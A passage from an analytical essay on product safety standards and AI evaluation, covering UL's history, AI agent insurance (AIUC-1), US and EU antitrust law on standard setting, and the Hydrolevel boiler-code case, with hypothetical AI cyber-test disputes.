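The best-known failure of UL's system involved circuit breakers made by Federal Pacific Electric. A breaker should cut the power when a circuit carries too much current, and UL's calibration tests check that it does this within set time limits. Reliance Electric bought Federal Pacific in 1979 and announced the following July that Federal Pacific appeared to have used improper practices to obtain UL labels for most of its breakers.

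Although UL had the laboratory, the label and the factory inspections, the possible defect became known only after a change of ownership, when Reliance found it through its own tests. ASHI's *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud* (2005) reports that a New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had cheated during testing to get UL's approval. Under a 2008 settlement, New Jersey homeowners who were the panels' original owners received $500, according to InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*.

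Federal officials never established how dangerous the breakers were. CPSC (1983) confirmed that they failed some of UL's calibration tests, but closed its investigation after two years. Reliance argued that the failures didn't create a hazard in ordinary homes, and the agency lacked the data to accept or reject this claim. Getting the data would have cost several million dollars, and the agency's annual budget was $34 million.

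So UL had a precise test, and a government agency could repeat it, but nobody could say what a failing result meant for the risk of a house fire. The same could easily happen with AI. A regulator might confirm that a model had exceeded the threshold in a cyber test and still be unable to say how much more likely a real attack had become. It would be better to research how test results relate to the risk of real attacks before the threshold becomes a rule.

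Critics have also accused UL of being too close to manufacturers and too slow to correct problems, citing halogen lamps, sprinklers, smoke detectors and toasters that carried its mark. According to its authorised history, UL retested the products and revised its recommendations to everyone's satisfaction. That account is generous, but it does suggest that outside pressure worked.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

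The insurers who first backed UL knew a lot about the losses they wanted to prevent, because American cities burned often and insurers could examine their claims for causes. The Chicago fire of 1871 alone destroyed more than 17,500 buildings. Even so, UL's president, Baron Whitaker, complained in the 1970s that accident information was a "missing link", because manufacturers resisted design changes unless somebody could connect an accident to the design.

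AI insurers have much less evidence about losses. They can start to record claims for leaked data or bad advice, but they have no history of catastrophic losses from which to estimate the chance of one. A very large loss might also exceed the policy's limit, and an insurer has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that limit.

A fire insurer paid when a customer's building burned down, whereas a lab's liability insurer pays only if the lab is legally responsible for the harm. If a state protects labs that pass a standard test from liability, it also protects their insurers, who then have less reason to insist on a better test. A legislature that wants insurers to push for better tests should be careful about giving labs this protection.

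UL also tested products that stayed much the same from year to year, so factory inspectors could compare a new toaster with the approved one. AI is easier to check in one respect, since every copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can be identical. But a lab can change the safeguards, instructions and tools around the model at any time, and each change may affect what the model can do. The equivalent of a factory visit would be an unannounced test of the version customers are using.

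AI evaluation results are also harder to repeat. UL's fire tests heat a wall or column along a fixed curve of temperature over time, so two laboratories can create nearly the same fire. AI scores vary from run to run and with the evaluator's skill at eliciting the model's capabilities. Evaluators can deal with random variation by running the test many times, but skill is harder to standardise.

The biggest difference between UL and an evaluator of frontier models may be the number of clients. UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports more than 80,000 customers, so UL can usually afford to lose one. An AI evaluator might have five, and losing one could mean laying off a fifth of its staff. Charging for failed tests, as UL does, wouldn't solve this. The evaluator would need money that no single lab could withdraw, such as the pooled fees in the Gujarat experiment.

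UL's AI standards have so far concentrated on machines, where its experience is most relevant. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. Developers who follow it set out a structured argument, with evidence, that their product is safe, and there is no single pass mark. UL 3300 covers robots that provide services, information or entertainment. PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* reports that OSHA added UL 3300 to the test standards for its laboratory programme on 31 December 2025. Neither standard measures whether a general-purpose model can break into a network.

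### Insurance for AI agents

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to revive the link between insurance and testing. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million in funding and a standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk. Another co-founder, Dattani, had been chief operating officer of the evaluator METR, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

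AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and data protection. Outside auditors collect evidence each year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. This suits a changing product better than a one-time certification would. In February 2026 the voice company ElevenLabs obtained the first insurance policy based on the standard. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* says certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other adversarial tests.

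AIUC combines jobs that UL has gradually separated.

| Job | UL in 1912 | UL today | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | UL | UL Standards & Engagement | AIUC |
| Running the tests | UL | UL Solutions or a rival | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | UL | The laboratory chosen by the manufacturer | AIUC |
| Outside checks | Expert council with many insurers | OSHA, for workplace products | Auditors accredited by AIUC |
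| Selling insurance | The fire insurers who funded UL | Separate insurers | AIUC, with backing from traditional insurers |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser sees a risk of conflicts of interest in this design and compares it to credit rating agencies, which companies pay to rate them. The client also chooses the auditor. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the client can decide which system to submit and which tools and data to include. A buyer who sees the certificate might be using a different version from the one that was audited.

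The founders reply that AIUC would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses. This argument is reasonable, and that exposure to losses is the main difference between AIUC and a rating agency. But AIUC also earns money by certifying more clients and selling them policies, and traditional insurers back the coverage. The strength of AIUC's incentive to certify carefully depends on how much of each loss it pays itself. A company or regulator considering AIUC-1 should ask for that figure and the claims record.

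The coverage also determines which harms AIUC has reason to test for. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes a policy that covers leaked data and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the AI). That gives AIUC good reason to test whether a voice agent invents a refund policy, but little reason to test whether the underlying model could help someone attack a hospital.

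## How antitrust law judges a standard

In 1912 UL took over inspections from a wire bureau whose members faced prosecution for fixing prices. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against such agreements, also applies to standards that competitors write together. Section 1, reproduced by FindLaw, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would forbid most business. Even a contract with one supplier can keep a firm from buying elsewhere.

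Breaking section 1 can be a crime, but prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets. A standards developer has more to fear from lawsuits by companies its standard shuts out. Under the provision in Justia's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone injured in their business by an antitrust violation can recover "threefold the damages", plus legal costs.

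Courts use two main tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement without examining the effects, so competitors who fixed prices can't defend themselves by showing that the prices were fair. Under the rule of reason, they study the market and weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Most cases fall under the rule of reason, according to Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Courts occasionally take a "quick look", a shortened inquiry for agreements whose harm to customers would be obvious to anyone with a basic knowledge of economics.

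### An excluded developer's lawsuit

Suppose an association of six AI labs publishes a cyberattack test with a pass mark. The test counts a model's safeguards only if the developer runs the model on its own servers, so a model that customers download and run themselves can't pass. Three of the members also own large cloud services, which soon stop offering models that fail the test. A small developer of downloadable models loses most of its sales and sues the association and its members.

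The developer first has to prove an agreement. The association adopted the test by a vote, but the developer lost sales because the cloud companies refused to host its model. If each company decided independently that an uncertified model was a bad risk, the refusals don't violate section 1, even if all three came in the same week. If the association's rules told members to host only models that pass, the developer would have the agreement in writing.

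Without a written rule, the developer would need other evidence, and courts disagree about how much a shared association proves. In a case about drug discounts, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the companies' service together on a trade association's board helped make a conspiracy plausible. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, filed jointly with the National Association of Manufacturers, urges the Supreme Court to take the case and lists several appeals courts that have refused to infer a conspiracy from membership. One of them, in *Hobart-Mayfield* (2022), rejected a claim by the maker of a football helmet attachment against the body that writes helmet standards. Although the brief argues for one side, it acknowledges that the First Circuit has also counted membership as evidence.

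The developer would then call the refusals a group boycott and ask the court to apply the per se rule. Unless the standard was plainly a cover for keeping rivals out, the court would probably apply the rule of reason instead, and the developer would have to show that the defendants had market power. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, observes that an association covering a whole industry typically has it. The labs would reply that customers can get models from many other developers, including foreign ones, and can rent computing power elsewhere. Whether the labs had market power would depend on whether those substitutes are good enough to stop them from raising prices.

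The developer also has to show harm to competition, not just its own lost sales, and many rule-of-reason claims fail at this stage. If a dozen good models remain available and prices keep falling, customers have lost little. The developer would have a stronger case if cheap downloadable models had been holding down the labs' prices, and those prices rose after the cloud companies dropped the downloadable models.

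If the developer succeeds, the association has to justify the standard by its benefits to competition. It has a decent argument. Most customers can't run a serious cyber test themselves, so a common one helps them compare models, and anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. An argument that public safety matters more than competition would be weaker, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar one in *Professional Engineers* (1978).

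The developer can still win by identifying a less restrictive way to get the same benefits. The association could, for example, publish separate scores with and without safeguards and let each cloud company decide what to host. The labs would say that customers need a simple pass-or-fail result. If the court finds no workable alternative, it may still weigh the proven harm against the benefits.

### From suspicion to tolerance

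Hovenkamp traces the Supreme Court's approval of standard setting to *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925). The approval was indirect because the government did not challenge the association's work on standardising flooring. The case concerned average costs, freight rates and figures on sales, prices and stocks that the association circulated among 22 companies, which made about 70% of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. The Court allowed the exchange because the sales figures described past transactions, did not identify individual companies and were open to the public, and because nobody had proved an agreement on prices or output.

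The Court was much more suspicious in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and burner manufacturers, tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners alleged that its ceramic burner failed twice although it was safer and more efficient than approved models, that the tests had no objective standards, and that competitors influenced them. It also alleged that utilities refused to supply gas to anyone using the burner. Without deciding whether the burner was any good, the Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation, even though the loss of one small manufacturer might make little difference to the economy. The refusal to supply gas was central because it made the burner unusable, whereas customers could have ignored a missing seal.

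*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) narrowed the per se rule for such exclusions. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled Pacific Stationery without explanation, notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse but lost its share of the profits. An appeals court applied the per se rule because there had been no hearing. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, and that the rule shouldn't apply unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed. An AI association is more exposed to the per se rule than a stationery cooperative, since some of its members may control the computing power or cloud marketplaces that a small developer depends on.

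Federal appeals courts have gone further in upholding standards. In *Eliason v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1980), the Sixth Circuit ruled against a refrigerator manufacturer that had challenged the foundation's rejection of its design. Hovenkamp reports that the court ruled this way because the standard gave manufacturers objectively reasonable requirements before they put products on the market and gave states reasonable criteria for their own safety rules. A challenger had to show either discrimination in favour of its competitors or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable" as a whole.

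Two rulings from 1988 show that it matters whether buyers can ignore a standard. Consolidated Metal Products made rods for oil-well pumps, and the American Petroleum Institute at first refused to let it use the institute's mark. The Fifth Circuit found no violation, because the institute had only given its opinion and oil companies were free to buy unmarked rods. In *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute*, a manufacturer of pipe couplings complained that an association of pipe makers had published a specification for a different design. The First Circuit ruled for the association. The court reasoned that a common specification could help buyers identify suitable couplings, and that Clamp-All hadn't proved harm to competition that would outweigh this benefit.

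These rulings give AI labs considerable room to publish a demanding test. They give the cloud companies in the example less protection if those companies agreed to refuse every model that failed, because that agreement would look more like the gas utilities' refusal than the petroleum institute's opinion.

Good procedures help a standards developer but don't settle the case. Baron, Contreras and Larouche, in *Balance and Standardization*, explain that following accepted procedures may not protect an association from liability, and that breaking them isn't necessarily an antitrust violation. They cite James Anton and Dennis Yao, who argued in 1995 that courts should also assess whether a standard has a reasonable substantive basis. In the oil-rod case, the Fifth Circuit was wary of this because judges would end up reviewing technical decisions. With a cyber test, a court could probably tell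 more easily whether the labs had answered an objection than whether a five-hour time limit was sensible.

### Hovenkamp's case for an AI standards body

Hovenkamp, a leading American antitrust scholar, applied this case law to AI in September 2026. He doubts that legislation alone is enough, because too many interest groups shape it and it changes too slowly. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to former FTC chair Lina Khan, that enforcement after harm occurs is enough. He argues that this view makes it hard to explain why so many industries have bodies that set safety standards in advance.

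Hovenkamp's preferred solution is a properly constructed private or mixed public-private standards body. It could identify unsafe products, and its members could agree not to deploy them. Insurers could join and refuse to cover products that didn't meet the standard. He expects courts to defer to a reasonable process, but points to *Allied Tube* and *Hydrolevel* as cases where competitors abused the standard-setting process. He is much less hopeful about a bare agreement to restrain AI innovation, because labs would choose the most profitable amount of innovation, which would probably be well below what the public needs.

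This reading of the cases is sound, but courts may give AI tests somewhat less deference than they gave refrigerator standards. The refrigerator standard specified what manufacturers had to build. An AI developer may not know in advance whether its model will pass, because the questions are secret and the score depends partly on how well the evaluator elicits the model's abilities. A rejected developer could more plausibly claim discrimination if the evaluator spent 40 hours probing its model and only five on an association member's. An association could reduce this risk by using the same time and token budgets for every developer and letting an outside tester repeat a disputed test.

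Hovenkamp suggests that members could refuse to deploy unsafe products. Such a refusal is reasonably consistent with the case law if it rests on a published test and applies equally to members and outsiders. It would be harder to defend if the association had no clear definition of "unsafe", or if members voted on rivals' models one at a time.

### What the 2004 Act protects

Congress gave standards developers some relief in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, reasoning that they don't stand to benefit from antitrust violations and have little money to defend themselves in court. The statute's second part raised the maximum penalties for antitrust violations, from $10 million to $100 million in corporate fines and from three years to ten in prison.

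To qualify for the 2004 Act's antitrust benefit, an organisation must write voluntary consensus standards through procedures with the five attributes in OMB Circular A-119. Federal agencies also prefer standards written this way. A group that let only its member labs vote would have trouble showing openness or balance, although it could still defend its standards under ordinary antitrust law.

The Act refers to the 1998 edition of the Circular, so a court might not treat OMB's fuller explanation of balance, published in 2016, as binding under the Act. However, Congress said in its findings that balance should prevent any single group from dominating, and an excluded developer could cite that.

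A qualifying organisation's standards work automatically falls under the rule of reason, according to an FTC notice. Special rules also apply to legal fees. To limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, the organisation must notify both the FTC and the Justice Department within 90 days of starting the work, giving its name, main address and documents showing the project's nature and scope. The government then publishes a short notice in the *Federal Register*. An AI association that began with a cyber test and later added one for biological weapons should file again, because the first notice might not cover the new project.

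The Act covers both writing a standard and checking products against it, but it covers the checking only when the standards developer does it. Felstead raises the possibility that a single auditor serving all the labs could count as a standards body. This seems unlikely if the auditor only applies a test that someone else wrote. An auditor that also wrote the test would need a real consensus process to qualify.

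Member companies aren't covered. The definition excludes "the parties participating in" the organisation, and a separate clause preserves full liability for people who take part directly, aren't the organisation's full-time employees, and work in a business likely to benefit. An engineer whom a lab lends to the association for two days a week would therefore remain exposed to full liability. Venable (2004), a law firm's summary of the Act, mentions criticism that the Act should have protected members too.

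The exclusion makes sense, because the members are the ones who gain if a standard keeps a rival out. Suppose the excluded developer proves that the association and its members broke the law and cost it $40 million. If the association had filed its notice, it would owe at most $40 million plus any legal fees, but the member labs could still owe $120 million. A court could also judge the association under the rule of reason and the labs under the per se rule in the same lawsuit.

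Congress assumed that standards developers don't profit from antitrust violations. That assumption fits an independent organisation that earns its income from selling documents better than it fits an association funded and governed by AI labs. Such an association may not earn anything directly from excluding a small AI developer, but its staff depend on companies that profit from the exclusion.

The antivirus-testing dispute shows how an excluded company can challenge this protection. According to Contreras, Symantec, one of the association's main members, asked the court to dismiss the per se claims because of the Act. The Justice Department argued that the court first had to decide whether the association was balanced enough to qualify. Baron and Larouche (2019) thought the department was reading "balance" too narrowly. An AI association should still expect a plaintiff to ask who held its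 seats, and should keep records showing who did.

### What competitors may tell each other

Members of a working group on AI evaluation have to discuss technical details that they would normally keep from one another. They may need to compare how often their models succeed, how much computing the tests use and which elicitation methods work best. They have no obvious reason to discuss release dates or planned prices. A company that learns a rival's next model is six months away might delay its own launch or keep its prices high.

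The 2004 Act doesn't protect exchanges of information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution unless the standards work reasonably requires them. It also doesn't protect agreements to fix prices or divide markets. Test scores for an unreleased model aren't clearly among these kinds of information, but an association would be wise to treat them as sensitive because they can reveal how good the model is and when it will be ready. An outside tester could collect each lab's scores and give the working group only an average, or the group could develop its method on models that are already public.

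In their 2025 joint exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models. Felstead regards this as a limitation, since tests on unreleased models could find problems earlier. But for competitors drafting a standard together, using public models carries much less antitrust risk. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also had an agreement to share safety information since 2025, but few details of how it works are public. They could reassure outsiders by publishing the agreement's limits on what they may discuss.

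The agencies once offered a clearer safe zone for some information exchanges, but they withdrew it in 2023. The guidance, written for health care in the 1990s and also used by other industries, covered surveys run by a third party with data more than three months old. Each figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. Six AI labs could have met the five-company minimum but still exceeded the 25% limit if one lab were much larger than the rest.

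### No guidelines since December 2024

From 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These created a safety zone for most collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The largest AI labs together would probably have exceeded that share, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies analysed bigger collaborations.

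The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without a replacement. Their reasons, quoted in Cadwalader's *In a once in a generation opportunity*, included newer court rulings and "outdated analytical methods". Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, dissented, according to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*. The withdrawal didn't change the Sherman Act, but it removed the most convenient official account of how enforcers apply it.

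In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. The FTC announcement mentioned data sharing and algorithmic pricing, and set a 24 April deadline for comments. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and gave AI as a leading example of a market where companies may need to collaborate. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They hadn't issued new ones by early December.

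Before carrying out a plan, an association can describe it to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter gives some comfort but no immunity, since the department can change its mind and an excluded company can sue regardless. The letter also covers only the plan described, so adding a pass mark later might require a new request.

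The Justice Department may want an association to change its procedures before it issues a favourable letter. It investigated the GSMA, an association of mobile network operators that writes standards for phones, including those for embedded SIM cards. The department was concerned that the process unfairly favoured operators over companies such as equipment makers. It issued a favourable letter in 2019, after the GSMA made significant changes to its procedures, as Baron and colleagues describe. An AI association could make such changes before applying, for instance by giving outside testers and smaller developers votes on the final text.

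Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI safety cooperation, but many wanted guidance. One asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for letters and warned that industries have long used safety to excuse anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance to legislation because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily. This helps when the technology changes quickly but gives little security to an association planning years of work, as the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines showed.

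Legislation has some support. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill intended to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Officials have been cautious. A senior American enforcer quoted in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* said the agencies needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. An association with a specific test and a published procedure could give the agencies something to assess. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the labs already have more room to cooperate than the argument over an exemption suggests.

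### Europe's conditions for a safe standard

EU competition law offers standards developers more specific advice. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless they improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the gains, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain when a standard normally falls outside the prohibition altogether.

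| | US 2004 Act | EU 2023 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Interested parties, with no group dominating | All competitors in the affected markets |
| Procedure | Due process, appeals and consensus | Transparent at each stage |
| Duty to follow the standard | Not addressed directly | None |
| Access to the standard | Essential information readily available | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |
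| Who benefits from meeting the conditions | The standards developer | Everyone in the agreement |
| Result | Rule of reason, with single damages after notice | Normally no restriction of competition |

The European conditions would help AI labs more, because they cover the companies as well as the association. But they do less for the public, because a process open to every AI developer could satisfy them without giving a vote to a hospital, an insurer or a university. EU law deals with wider representation separately, in its rules on European standards bodies.

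If the cloud companies in the example had agreed to host only models that pass, they would not meet the condition that nobody has to follow the standard, and the association couldn't rely on the safe conditions. The Commission would then examine the agreement's effects, including the market shares involved and whether rejected developers had another route to customers. If the association used the standard to pressure others into refusing rivals' products, the guidelines would treat that kind of agreement as a restriction "by object", so the Commission wouldn't need to prove its effects.

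Under the 2023 guidelines, early work by a limited group may be acceptable if several standards compete, if a larger group couldn't have produced the standard, or if the restriction is temporary and all competitors can take part at important stages. A few labs could therefore draft a cyber test quickly, as long as they then opened it to other developers while the test's time limit and pass mark could still change.

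## When an association answers for its committee members: the Hydrolevel case

A company can use a standard against a rival without changing its text if the company's own people answer questions about what the standard means. This happened in 1971 at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members. In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, by six votes to three, for what two of its volunteers had done.

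ASME wasn't an industry association, and its volunteers took part as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. Its more than 400 codes and standards were only advisory, but 46 states had adopted one of them, the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code.

### Two ways to shut off a boiler

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel when the water drops too far. Paragraph HG-605 of ASME's code required every automatic cutoff to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, which is on the outside of the boiler and shows the water level inside.

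McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for decades with a floating bulb that sank with the water and tripped a switch. Hydrolevel, which entered the market in 1965, used a fixed electric probe that cut off the fuel when the water dropped below it. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so its level could briefly dip below the probe while the boiler still held plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a delay of 60 to 90 seconds to avoid needless shutdowns, according to the Second Circuit's *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981).

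A fuel cutoff with the delay could satisfy HG-605 as long as its probe sat high enough. For example, if the water in a leaking boiler fell by one centimetre a minute, a probe with a 90-second delay would need to sit at least 1.5 centimetres above the lowest visible point on the glass to stop the fuel in time.

### A question written to get a "no"

In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought M&M's cutoffs for years, decided to switch to Hydrolevel's. M&M was well placed to respond because its vice president for research, John James, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted the code's section on heating boilers. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the country's leading boiler insurer. His neutrality was open to question because the conglomerate ITT held a controlling interest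 in Hartford and bought M&M within the year.

James and Eugene Mitchell, M&M's head of sales, discussed the code with Hardin over dinner at a Chicago hotel, according to a Texas A&M University teaching case, *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995). M&M then decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met HG-605. James and Hardin worked on the letter together and chose wording they thought would produce a negative answer.

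The letter went out on 12 April under Mitchell's name and didn't mention Hydrolevel. It asked whether a cutoff had to operate immediately at the lowest visible water level or could include a delay and operate after the water had fallen below that level. The question left out a delayed cutoff placed high enough to stop the fuel in time, which was the possibility that mattered. M&M got what it wanted with a slanted question, although Hovenkamp summarises the case as one in which competitors submitted false statements.

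W. Bradford Hoyt, the ASME employee who handled such letters, followed the usual procedure and sent the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who had helped to write the question. ASME's rules let Hardin answer it alone by treating the reply as an "unofficial communication", and nobody reviewed that choice. He wrote that a cutoff had to operate "immediately and positively" and that a delay would leave no positive assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. Hoyt signed the reply without checking its accuracy and mailed it on ASME stationery on 29 April.

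The Second Circuit pointed out that Hardin's reasoning was flawed because whether a delay was dangerous depended on where the cutoff was set. Even so, his letter let M&M's salesmen tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code. The letter took 17 days and had much the same effect on buyers as an amendment banning time delays would have had. But an amendment would have gone before other committee members, some of whom might have spotted the error.

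### How ASME handled the complaint

Hydrolevel learned about the letter months later from a former customer. In March 1972 it demanded that ASME send a correction to everyone who might have received the letter. Hoyt put the complaint on the agenda of the main committee and of the same subcommittee, which James now chaired. James stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion, according to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp*, but reported its recommendation to the main committee and suggested a paragraph for the reply.

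In June ASME told Hydrolevel that the code didn't prohibit time delays. But in the same letter it "confirmed the intent" of the earlier reply and added James's warning that any delay had to end before the water fell out of sight. Each statement was defensible, but together they gave nervous buyers little reassurance, and Hydrolevel continued to meet resistance.

After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the dispute in July 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped draft the original question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975, and Hydrolevel sued within months. In 1973 an M&M executive had recommended keeping him, and credited much of the company's success to his skill at getting code-writing committees to "legislate" in its favour.

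Before the trial began, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets for salvage value, except the lawsuit. M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME went to trial, and a jury put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and trebled the rest, as antitrust law requires, for a total of $7.5 million. The Second Circuit found the damages excessive and ordered a new trial on the amount. The second jury awarded $1.1 million, or $3.3 million after trebling. The parties also claimed more than $4 million in legal fees, and ASME finally settled for $4.75 million, almost six times what M&M and Hartford had paid combined.

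### Why ASME had to pay

The trial judge had told the jury that ASME was liable only if it had ratified (adopted as its own) its volunteers' conduct or if they had acted in ASME's interests. The jury still found against ASME. The Supreme Court could have upheld the verdict on that basis, as Chief Justice Burger wanted, but five justices endorsed a broader rule under which Hydrolevel didn't need to prove either point.

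The Court relied on apparent authority. An organisation that leads outsiders to believe someone speaks for it can be liable for what that person does in the role, even if the person is secretly serving somebody else. In 1929 the Court had held a railroad liable for an employee who, acting only for his own gain, defrauded a customer with a forged shipping document. ASME had given Hardin the job of answering questions about the boiler code, and customers trusted the answer because it came from ASME.

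Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, explained why the narrower rules would work badly. If an association were liable only for conduct it had ratified, it could protect itself by not finding out what its committees were doing. ASME's failed investigation suggests how easily that could happen. Requiring an intent to benefit the association would make no sense either, since a competitor loses the same sales to a misleading letter whoever profits from it. ASME also benefited from its codes, including through fees, prestige and influence.

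Under the ruling, a plaintiff still has to prove an antitrust violation, not just that an association's interpretation hurt its product. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that the case didn't involve a good-faith interpretation "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations". An AI association that honestly misread its own test would be in a much stronger position than ASME.

### The dissent's objection

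Justice Powell, joined by Justices White and Rehnquist, thought the rule far too harsh for a non-profit that depends on volunteers. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one dishonest answer had exposed the organisation to a crippling judgment. M&M, which gained from the scheme, had paid much less. Powell doubted that any procedure could stop a determined fraud, because a member could forge evidence to get past reviewers. He feared that associations would stop answering questions, which would make the public less safe.

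The majority replied that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent abuse by all its volunteers, and that the threat of liability would give it a strong reason to do so. ASME had already started publishing its written interpretations. In a few cases, a review had revealed technical errors, and ASME had published corrections.

Powell was right that the cost fell unevenly, and although the majority expected plaintiffs usually to prefer pursuing the company, that didn't fit this case. But his argument about prevention is weaker. ASME's procedure let one man answer his own question, so Hardin and James didn't need to forge anything. ASME also continued to answer inquiries. Its *Standards Inquiries, Interpretations and Cases* (2024), a training guide for its committees, states that anyone can submit one.

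Powell also warned that ASME would be liable if a building employee stole its stationery and gave it to M&M. His example seems to stretch the doctrine, which depends on what the organisation itself leads outsiders to believe. ASME had made Hardin a chairman, but it hadn't presented its building staff as experts on boilers.

### A hypothetical AI case

Suppose an industry association publishes a cyber standard that requires a model's safeguards to block functional attack code before it reaches the user. Lab A's safeguard interrupts the model while it is writing. Lab B lets its model finish, has a second model check the answer, and then releases or blocks it. Both designs can satisfy the standard.

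Lab B wins a large hospital chain's business from Lab A, whose employee chairs the committee that interprets the standard. The chair helps a colleague in sales write to the association. The colleague asks, without naming any product, whether a safeguard must act while the model is writing or may wait until the model has produced attack code. The chair replies on the association's letterhead that safeguards must act immediately, because any delay could let dangerous code out. Lab A's sales team forwards the reply to hospitals, so Lab B's model appears to fail a standard that it meets.

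If Lab B could prove an antitrust violation, the association might be liable along with Lab A, even if its staff knew nothing about the scheme. The 2004 Act could limit the association's share to actual damages if the association had filed the required notice. The table lists the controls that could have stopped the reply or limited the harm, with ASME's present version of each.

| Control | Effect in the hypothetical | ASME's version |
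|---|---|---|
| Recusal | The chair discloses the sales team's letter and lets someone else handle it | Volunteers must step aside when loyalty to another interest controls their judgment |
| Review by unconflicted members | Somebody notices that Lab B checks answers before releasing them | A committee vote, or a unanimous panel of at least five with no interest category in the majority |
| Published interpretations | Lab B can read the reply before it loses customers | A searchable online database |
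| Appeal | People who had no part in the reply reconsider it | Each reply tells readers that they can appeal |

ASME introduced most of these protections in the years around the ruling. According to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp*, the society began requiring five people instead of two to review an interpretation, printed notice of the right to appeal on its letterhead, and made staff and committee members sign conflict-of-interest pledges. It also required each committee to review its own work every two years and ask whether it had served the public interest.

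The controls depend on each other. If Hardin had simply recused himself, the question might have gone to James, the vice chairman. The teaching case suggests that Hardin should have passed the question to the subcommittee, excluding James, or told Hoyt that he had helped draft it. An appeal also does little good if it goes back to the people who caused the problem, as Hydrolevel's complaint did.

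Recusal is hard to enforce when volunteers judge their own conflicts. Hardin may have sincerely believed that his interpretation was correct. ASME's *Legal Implications of Standards and Certification Activities* (2017) addresses this problem by requiring further steps even when a member only appears to have a conflict. The member can explain the situation to colleagues, who then vote by secret ballot, and the member may continue only if three-quarters agree that this won't unreasonably jeopardise the integrity of the decision. Any other member can also start this process.

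The policy doesn't treat membership of an interest category as a conflict in itself, which is sensible because removing every manufacturer would upset the committee's balance. An AI committee could likewise let lab employees help interpret a test in general but exclude them when an answer would directly affect their employer's product or a close competitor's. It might then struggle to find five qualified people, and would probably need reviewers from universities or government institutes.

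ASME also forbids interpretations that approve, rate or endorse a proprietary device. That rule alone wouldn't have protected Hydrolevel, because M&M's question named no device. Association staff would help more by asking which products an answer could affect and inviting their makers to comment before the committee replies. In the hypothetical, Lab B could then have briefly explained its design.

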